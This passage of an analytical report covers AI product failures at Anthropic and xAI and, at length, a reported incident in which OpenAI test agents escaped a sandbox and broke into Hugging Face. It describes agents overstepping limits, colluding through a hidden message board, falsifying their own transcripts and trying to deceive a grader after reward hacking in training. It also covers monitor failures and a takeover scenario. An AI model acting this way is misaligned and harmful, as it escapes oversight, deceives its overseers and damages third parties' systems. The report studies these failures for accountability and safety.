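Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so they have little effect on benchmark scores. The missing-word bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

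### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. In early April, according to *Mystery solved* (2026), Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of 6,852 session files containing more than 234,000 tool calls. Such records can show that an agent's work has got worse, but they can't easily show whether the weights, the prompt or the settings changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

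- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold sends with each request. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer.

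Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' programs, were not affected. This is a useful comparison, because the API gave them the same models without Claude Code. (OpenAI compared one model under two scaffolds after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.)

The memory bug's symptoms could have been mistaken for those of a weaker model. Claude kept working but had less and less record of the reasons for its actions, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug got past human and automated code review. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displays reasoning then suppressed the bug in most sessions, and staff missed it even when they tested builds meant for the public.

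Several weeks of testing had found no problem with the word limit. To measure its effect, engineers later removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of tests than they had used before release. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Willison (2026) concluded that the models "were not to blame" and the harness was, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) likewise reported that the weights were unaffected. Blaming only the harness is right for the memory bug but fits the word limit less well. Anthropic added the limit to restrain Opus 4.7, which is unusually verbose. By Anthropic's account, that verbosity also makes the model smarter on hard problems, so the scaffold caused the drop in quality by suppressing a trait of the model.

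Anthropic also chose the lower effort setting deliberately, to reduce long delays, even though its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort. It included a notice in the product. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is consistent with this choice if "model" means the weights. But users who suspected that somebody had deliberately made Claude Code think less were correct.

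Anthropic has an interest in showing that the model's weights were not at fault, because it can reverse a bad setting in a day, whereas a worse model would cast doubt on its main product. Still, both accounts include much that a company merely protecting itself would have left out, such as the weeks in which its tests found nothing and the trade-off it now calls wrong.

### Grok and "white genocide", May 2025

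Grok replies to people on X when they tag it in a post. On 14 May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked conspiracy theory, in answer to questions about baseball, video games and HBO Max. Late the next day xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, in the newsletter The Batch, pointed out that the company did not disclose the wording or name the employee.

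Outsiders could still test xAI's explanation. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?" Grok answered about white genocide. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that chatbots' answers normally vary, but Grok's made nearly identical points whatever the question, so someone had evidently hard-coded them. Other researchers got similar replies when they began their prompts with an instruction to treat the claims of white genocide as true, according to The News Minute's *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*. Their test shows that a prompt could have produced the posts, and with Golbeck's observation, it makes xAI's account quite believable.

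Grok's own explanations were much weaker evidence. It told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that it had received such an instruction and supplied the alleged text, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned against trusting a chatbot on this. Grok later denied receiving any instruction and blamed over-weighted training data.

xAI had blamed an employee before. In February users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, as saying that the company reverted the line once people pointed it out and that Musk had not been involved. Calling a change unauthorised moves the fault from the company to one person. But xAI ran the review process that its employee got around in May, three months after the first embarrassment. It promised that staff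 would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

### Old instructions and "MechaHitler", July 2025

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time the prompt was public. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the preceding weekend xAI had told the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) noted another new instruction, to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* named both as likely contributors. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction on the day of the posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

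xAI's own explanation changed during the week. An early statement from the Grok account, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *No Grok No* (2025) reproduces, talked of updating the model "where training could be improved". On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Then, late on 11 July, the company apologised and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it called "independent of the underlying language model". *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, preserves the thread, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the technical part.

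By this account, the update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and added a block of "deprecated" instructions to the model's input. xAI switched off the bot some 16 hours later. Its engineers tested the instructions by removing them selectively, and traced the posts to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The company concluded that in a hateful thread, these lines led Grok to match the hatred instead of answering responsibly or refusing. After deleting the block, engineers simulated the threads that had set Grok off and reported that the fix worked.

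None of the three was among the lines that commentators had singled out in the published prompt. xAI had published one file while the live bot was also receiving instructions from somewhere else, so even careful readers of the file could not have found them. Outsiders also could not infer the cause from the fix, because xAI removed the "politically incorrect" directive, disabled the bot and deleted the old block within days of each other. The company's own tests could separate the effects of these changes, but it published no sample replies or failure rates from them.

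The word "deprecated" implies that the instructions had been in use before, and at least one passage had. The lines telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority were in the prompt that the Associated Press saw on GitHub in May. If the three instructions blamed for the incident were also in use then and did no such damage, something else must have changed by July. Mowshowitz quotes an X user who noticed that xAI had recently removed warnings about relying on X posts and web results, which xAI did not address.

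The New York Times came closest to repeating xAI's method independently. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, with prompts xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with the May prompt and named the left with the July prompt. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The version xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't use these prompts, gave more neutral answers.

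That is strong evidence that the prompts changed Grok's politics. It also suggests that the published lines alone could not have caused the July outburst, because the reported shifts are far milder than praising Hitler. But survey questions are much gentler than the threads on X, and the reported test did not include the old block.

### Was the fault "independent of the underlying language model"?

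In one sense xAI's phrase is accurate. The update changed the text the model received but not its weights, and the company said that no other service using its models had misbehaved. Mowshowitz had also heard of trouble only with the public bot, while the private version of Grok seemed normal. xAI did not say whether the other services ran the same weights, but if they did, this is good evidence that the outburst required something specific to the public bot.

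But the model may also have been a cause, as it was in the payment case. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so that material had to come from the thread, anything the bot looked up or what the model had learned in training. Engadget reports that Grok made some of its Nazi references unprompted. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online text.

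xAI kept the model and varied the instructions. To clear the model, somebody would also have to keep the instructions and the threads and vary the model. If Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had praised Hitler under the same conditions, xAI's description would be fair. If they had refused, Grok's training would count as a cause alongside the old code. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that the published "politically incorrect" line would not have had this effect on rival models, but he wrote before xAI disclosed the other instructions and reported no test. Since the company printed the old block in its thread, anyone with access to several models could have tried it. Anthropic's corrupted-output fault passes the equivalent test, because it damaged three different models in the same way.

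The description fits Grok's May incident better than its July one. The May prompt apparently contained the claim itself, so the model only had to follow the prompt, whereas the July prompt set a tone and left the model to generate the content.

xAI also had commercial reasons to clear the model. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the outburst, and a flaw in the training of its models would have been a much worse problem for that launch than a piece of old code. Yet xAI trained the model, wrote the prompts and ran the bot, so moving the fault from one part to another leaves it inside the same company. A group of members of Congress put the more awkward questions in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which asks what tests xAI completes before an update goes public and brings up the checks that it had promised in May. The July thread describes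 extensive standard testing but does not say whether the update of 7 July went through it.

Before xAI published its explanation, an expert quoted in Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025) predicted that a real fix would probably require retraining the model. Removing the instructions seems to have been enough to stop the outburst, but Grok's wider weakness lasted longer. Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested how well six models recognised antisemitism and other extremism. Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, against 80 for Claude, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. Recognising hatred is a different task from refusing to write it, and the scores don't separate the effects of weights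 and prompts, but they make it less plausible that one night's update was the whole problem.

The name "MechaHitler" reappeared within days. In a statement on 15 July, quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the meme about its predecessor. The company changed the prompt again.

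## OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face: what the investigators found

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was both developer and operator, since it had trained the models, set up the test and hosted most of the machines. It counted how it had trained the model among the causes, whereas Anthropic and xAI had traced their products' faults to something other than the weights.

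Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its products from helping with attacks, to test how well the models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI hosted itself. Agents in separate sandboxes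 shared this store, which could reach the internet.

METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### From the first notes to the shutdown

| Date (2026) | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | In training, agents whose tasks lack a needed file leave notes for one another in Artifactory, and later reach the internet through it | In late May one team sees an agent using this message board, and sees forbidden internet access |
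| 26–27 June | Agents working on ExploitGym become administrators of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes Artifactory | Staff find the administrator access, close the known routes and rebuild Artifactory, which erases the board; hacking tests resume on the 7th |
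| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again, start a new board, post 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that they found exposed online, run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copy four private code repositories | OpenAI does not know about the break-in |
| 13–19 July | Agents get into OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets | On the 17th OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected; on the 19th an alert leads staff to stop the ExploitGym runs |

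Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone connected it with OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public the next day. By 23 July it had locked away the research model's weights and reported that all work with that model's family was shut down. It found one more version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

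About 1,200 agents used the July message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, as METR found.

### Training that rewarded the wrong behaviour

OpenAI trained the research model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and each reward makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. After the incident, engineers searched the records of those training runs and found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating. One agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time on a test website that offered no way to set the time. It took control of the machine and changed the time, and the grader marked the task as a success.

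Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), claims only that reinforcing it "may have contributed" to what the agents did in July. That caution is right, because a model also becomes more capable during training and so will find more openings even without being rewarded for using them. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to repeat a training run without those rewards and compare the results. That would be expensive, and the company has not reported doing it.

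The message board has a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and believes this habit spread to improvised channels. During one training run, the total rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

Model and infrastructure causes are hard to separate here. The research model was in training while the first message board existed and while agents could reach the internet through Artifactory, so a hole in the infrastructure may have shaped the model's learned behaviour. Staff erased the messages when they rebuilt Artifactory in early July, but anything the model had learned from using them was still in its weights. An investigator who classifies the May hole as "infrastructure" and the July behaviour as "model" could miss that the first may have helped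 to produce the second.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board. The other 700 tasks made up the remaining 7 per cent, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

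Both groups of tasks used the same models, the same kind of scaffold and the same package store, so something about the unsolved tasks led agents to the board. A task without a known solution does no harm if the model gives up, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and found that the agents rarely gave up on anything. It had also given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy. The 47-fold difference therefore came from the combination of a task without a known solution, a model that keeps trying and an operator who lets it continue.

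The figure does not show how much each of them contributed. An agent with a hopeless task keeps working after others have solved theirs and stopped, so it has more time to come across the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the more reasoning they did. Some of the 47-fold difference may therefore come from time alone. Stopping all agents after the same number of steps, and comparing only those still working, would help separate the effect of time from the effect of a hopeless task. The figure also counts tasks discussed, not agents that attacked anything, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance that an agent with a hopeless task would join a break-in.

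The number of tasks never solved, 198, may understate how many are impossible to solve as intended. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved with the intended vulnerability, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models had produced "correct" answers to roughly 70 or more of these tasks. They could have done so by getting the flag another way, since OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag.

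Removing the impossible tasks from ExploitGym would not have solved the whole problem. The first board began in May with different tasks, which were impossible because files were missing or inaccessible. OpenAI set those tasks unintentionally, and says some broken tasks are hard to avoid in training at that scale. It now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which would also help with future faulty benchmarks.

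### Shared credentials and unknown flaws

OpenAI had given its agents the same credentials for Artifactory, and the agents used them to write their first notes without exploiting a software flaw. The credentials also helped agents become administrators on 26 June.

On 5 and 6 July, staff removed the shared credentials from new work and blocked the flaw they knew about. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents used other weaknesses in Artifactory to reach the internet again. They built the second board without the shared credentials. The credentials were a cause of the June compromise, but the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have happened without them, unless they contributed through what the model had learned in training.

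It is similarly hard to judge whether any single flaw in Artifactory was a cause. If JFrog had found and repaired one of the July flaws in time, the agents might well have found another, so no individual flaw counts as a cause under the but-for test, just as neither fire does in Gardner's example of the two arsonists. The test works better when applied to the whole arrangement, in which thousands of agents without internet access shared a service that had it, and any serious flaw in that service could let them out. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the test environment, which is a more thorough fix than patching it.

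Some Hugging Face users had left working credentials in a public dataset, and the company's servers had flaws that nobody had reported. These weaknesses also made Hugging Face easier to break into, though they may not have helped the agents elsewhere. Along the way, the agents took over a program that another company's customer was running on Modal, a cloud service.

### The same test in a production scaffold

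OpenAI's customers normally use its models inside a scaffold with several protections. The system prompt tells the model to stay within bounds, filters look for dangerous requests, and in the coding product Codex a second model can review risky actions before they happen. The ExploitGym agents had none of these. There was a good reason to switch off the filters, since the test could not measure the hacking ability of a model that refused to hack. But without these protections, containment depended mostly on the sandbox.

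After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents working on ExploitGym attack infrastructure outside their task. OpenAI reports that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the production scaffold and system prompt. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also tried the reviewing model on recorded runs, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

If the weights were the same on both sides of the comparison, the scaffold and the prompt made a very large difference, and the decision to run the agents without them was a cause. But this does not rule out the model as a cause, because a model that attacks outside systems a hundred times as often without a prompt stating its limits has an underlying tendency to attack them. As with Grok, only testing other companies' models under the same conditions would show how unusual that tendency is.

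According to METR, the task instructions limited agents to the intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. So the production prompt may work because it presents the limit as a question of what is permitted, whereas the task presented it as a condition for scoring. That is a guess, because OpenAI changed the prompt and the scaffold together and has not reported their separate effects. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had not published the prompt the agents received.

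OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rate or the number of runs. It calls the scaffold ChatGPT's in one part of the report and Codex's in another, and "can drop" sounds more like the best result than the average. Most importantly, it doesn't name the model it tested. It had restricted access to the research model in July, and told METR that its own researchers could no longer use it. The comparison may well have used a different model, in which case it is weaker evidence about the model behind most of the attack.

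Even if the hundredfold drop is real, the incident would not necessarily have been a hundred times smaller. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would be 6 per cent of them, and a hundredfold cut would leave 12. Twelve agents might never have noticed one another, but one agent started the main July board, and one agent posted the Hugging Face credentials. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took off, and over 90 per cent soon joined the attack. Only a small minority of agents found the board, but those that did were very likely to do what the others were doing. The scaffold comparison measures how often agents attack infrastructure. It would need to measure groups of agents with a shared board to predict what a better scaffold would have done in July.

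### Alerts after which the work went on

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning traces for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It calculates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. An ordinary security tool had already produced an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the on-call staff correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board but let it continue.

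The leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not know about the message board, although the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. They treated the incident as a compromised server. Staff closed the hole, rebuilt the server and went back to testing.

These decisions pass the but-for test more clearly than the training does. If OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym in June and kept it stopped until it understood what the agents were doing, there would have been no July run and no attack from it. A brief pause would have achieved much less. OpenAI paused its hacking tests in early July, and the agents got out again within hours of the restart. If OpenAI had understood that agents were cooperating and looking for ways out, rebuilding the server would have looked inadequate.

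OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ slightly on how far to blame its staff. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post says they "should have". The post also lists weaknesses in escalation as a separate cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused mainly on the missed warnings. OpenAI's new rules require responders to the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might have stopped the run on 27 June.

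OpenAI may also have had earlier warnings. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a New York Times report from September. According to the Times, two employees had emailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep releases on schedule. If that is accurate, the lack of monitoring was a choice that employees had questioned, not an oversight. Neither of the August reports mentions the exchange.

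### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Three researchers worked on site at the company for six days over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine employees. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon added about 200 more. The researchers took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Most of the sampled messages about the attack came from agents whose transcripts they didn't have, and a check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers could then match 93 of 100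 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and they found a likely author for nearly all the others.

The investigators learned only on their third visit, with the additional data, that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, and every case they saw was a small test. A report based on the first 285 transcripts would have missed it. This is a good reason to check how complete the records are before drawing conclusions, particularly when the company under investigation has selected them.

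Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for the three researchers to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol and checked samples by hand. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The researchers never caught Sol lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

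Sol's bias seemed to make the agents look better intentioned than they were, and perhaps more impressive. Its finding that they very rarely discussed hiding from humans is therefore less reliable than its finding that they tried to deceive the automated grader. The second finding is unflattering to the agents, and many quoted messages confirm it.

### What the agents wrote about their reasons

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the July board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred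 that a grader would examine how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating.

To test this, the researchers had Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
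| Credentials or infrastructure of general use | 66 |
| Exploring because there was an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting or replacing the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows are too close to tell from the table alone which motive was the main one. When Sol had to choose a main reason for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that the researchers did not have time to check the labels closely, and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

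The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version never checked how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it on the first night and passed. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents' actions did not improve their scores.

The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. Keeping answers off servers that the agents could reach might have helped if they had wanted answers. If they acted on a false belief about the grader, it might have been enough to tell them how the grading worked, or to give them an acceptable way to report a task as impossible. Some agents read the paper only after they had reached the internet, so the hole in the infrastructure also contributed to that belief.

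These reasons are better evidence than the confession at PocketOS, because the agents wrote them while they were acting, not afterwards. The agents' behaviour also fits the reasons, since many continued for days after they had the flag, which makes little sense if they only wanted the flag. They don't seem to have been writing for a reader, because they described their plans to deceive the grader quite openly in their reasoning, and a search for agents trying to manipulate the reasoning itself found none.

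But the traces are in a clipped shorthand, and the researchers admit that they could not always tell what a passage meant. OpenAI allowed them to print only thirty passages of reasoning verbatim, so outsiders have to rely on paraphrases for many of the others. As with any reasoning trace, the reason an agent wrote down may not be what produced its action. A rerun would be stronger evidence. Investigators could give the same tasks to two groups of agents, tell one group that the grader checks only the flag, and see whether that group still attacks anything. This would be the most useful experiment, but METR and Redwood could not run it with the research model because OpenAI had locked the model away, which was a sensible precaution.

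The traces show more clearly whether agents recognised that they were crossing a line. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One continued anyway, writing "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried.

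In July many agents stated the limit before they went past it, which is a reason to assign the model a larger share of the cause than at PocketOS, where the agent may have thought it was deleting test data. But the agent that paused might have stopped for good if the board had not existed, so its transcript is also evidence about the channel OpenAI had left open.

### What the outside inquiry could not find

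OpenAI and the outside researchers agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement left out how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how OpenAI had investigated and responded. OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

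Within those limits, the inquiry could look for causes in the agents' conduct, their influence on one another and the test, and it found causes in all three. It could hardly have found that the operator had been careless. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel described the same effect in accident manuals, where a theory rather than a contract set the limits. The alert of 27 June falls inside the agreed dates, but METR's sequence of events omits it, going from the administrator access on 26 June to the crash on 4 July. The independent report gives a vivid picture of the agents but almost none of the people who were supposed to be watching them.

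OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it says so. The report does not give how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, which limits what readers can conclude about causes. The research model accounts for 95 per cent of the attackers, or 19 for every one that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents on the two models were equally likely to join the attack if OpenAI launched them in that same proportion, but those on the research model were 19 times as likely to join if it launched equal numbers. Outside readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, so the 95 per cent figure is not evidence that the research model's special training made the difference.

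The researchers also disclose that they were aware a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

The public evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes mostly from OpenAI. Its admissions are fairly believable, since a company has little reason to invent an alert that its staff failed to act on, but it has more reason to leave out why they didn't act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. METR and Redwood have supplied much of what was missing about the models' reasoning. On the employees' reasoning,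 there is only a single sentence about the advice of 27 June, which gives no reasons. Official inquiries may eventually obtain relevant emails, and former staff have begun to speak. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed people who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that three former employees had published a letter responding to allegations about the reasons for the dismissals.

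## Rogue agents or a negligent company: the dispute over the Hugging Face incident

From late August 2026, most people arguing about the Hugging Face break-in relied on the same two reports but disagreed about what had gone wrong. Venkatesh Rao described the two extremes in his newsletter. Some people saw an early machine civilisation with its own institutions, while security sceptics saw badly isolated software, exposed passwords and an irresponsible test. A smaller group, mostly engineers who study system failures, distrusts the search for one main cause.

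### A warning about AI

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, and was surprised to find about 1,200 working together. She wrote in a personal essay that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. In her scenario, agents set up a hidden operation on the company's machines, sabotage the systems meant to detect it, and draw in newer models as the company builds them. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the agents in effect run it.

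Cotra expects agents will probably be able to take the first of these steps within about six months. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but later ones might try harder, so she is not sure there will be another warning this clear.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described it as the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and executed.

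This reading can be persuasive even to someone who rejects the takeover scenario. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for only a few hours after the restart. If agents can find flaws that nobody knows about, each new model may need a better sandbox than the last, and its developers can't be sure they have built one. The problem may also extend beyond OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping sandboxes or covering their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied models and information for the report. Unless most of those incidents happened at OpenAI, bad management there cannot explain them.

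### An ordinary failure of management

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) state the opposite view most sharply in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, which summarises their report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They analyse the incident in terms of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. The term resembles the language of workplace safety. After a chlorine leak, inspectors would ask about the valves, the alarms and the people who ignored them, even if the chemistry of the leak were new.

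Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between the first warning, on 26 May, and the shutdown of the last copy of the research model, on 29 July. In between, OpenAI's staff saw the message board, chose to let the run continue after an alert, and chose to restart the tests after finding that agents had taken over a server. They argue that an inquiry that starts with the model's behaviour risks helping the company defend itself, because the company can then present the event as new and unforeseeable.

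The timeline needs two corrections. First, its entry for 27 June describes a board on which some 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, but METR counted them on the later board, which began on 8 July, so the staff who responded in June had not seen activity on that scale. Second, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, the 54th day, and spent the remaining ten days on further shutdowns, including that of a copy it had overlooked. Even so, 54 days is a long time to leave such a problem running.

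Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, suggests that the warnings had so little effect because each team saw a different kind of problem. Researchers reading transcripts saw odd model behaviour, security staff saw suspicious network activity, and the people running the servers saw a fault in a service. Singh also draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found that repeated judgments that the risk was manageable had made technical problems acceptable. She called this process the normalisation of deviance. At OpenAI, repairing the server seems to have become a sufficient reason to restart the tests. Singh wants a safety team to review the findings of research and security staff together before any restart, with the power to refuse and a duty to record its reasons.

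If Singh is right, the incident could have happened without anyone at OpenAI being reckless at any single step. Klonick (2026) was harsher in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, published before the August reports. She argued that the models got out because "someone left the door open", and that OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement for how capable its models were. She wrote that a law requiring companies to build kill switches addresses the problem as OpenAI had framed it, a machine too powerful to hold. The events of June support her on this point, because OpenAI could have stopped the run at any time but its staff did not think they needed to.

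Her image of the open door now looks less accurate, because the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. OpenAI's mistake was to confine thousands of agents with software that it had not tested against them.

Outside experts also differed on how unusual OpenAI's carelessness was. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI apparently did not monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions, which he thinks should be standard. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the testing itself "totally normal" and said the models had become powerful enough for failures in testing to affect real systems. If Saxe is right, much of the blame belongs to a practice that several companies shared. That is less of an excuse for OpenAI after 27 June, when it had a specific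 alert about its own test.

### No single cause

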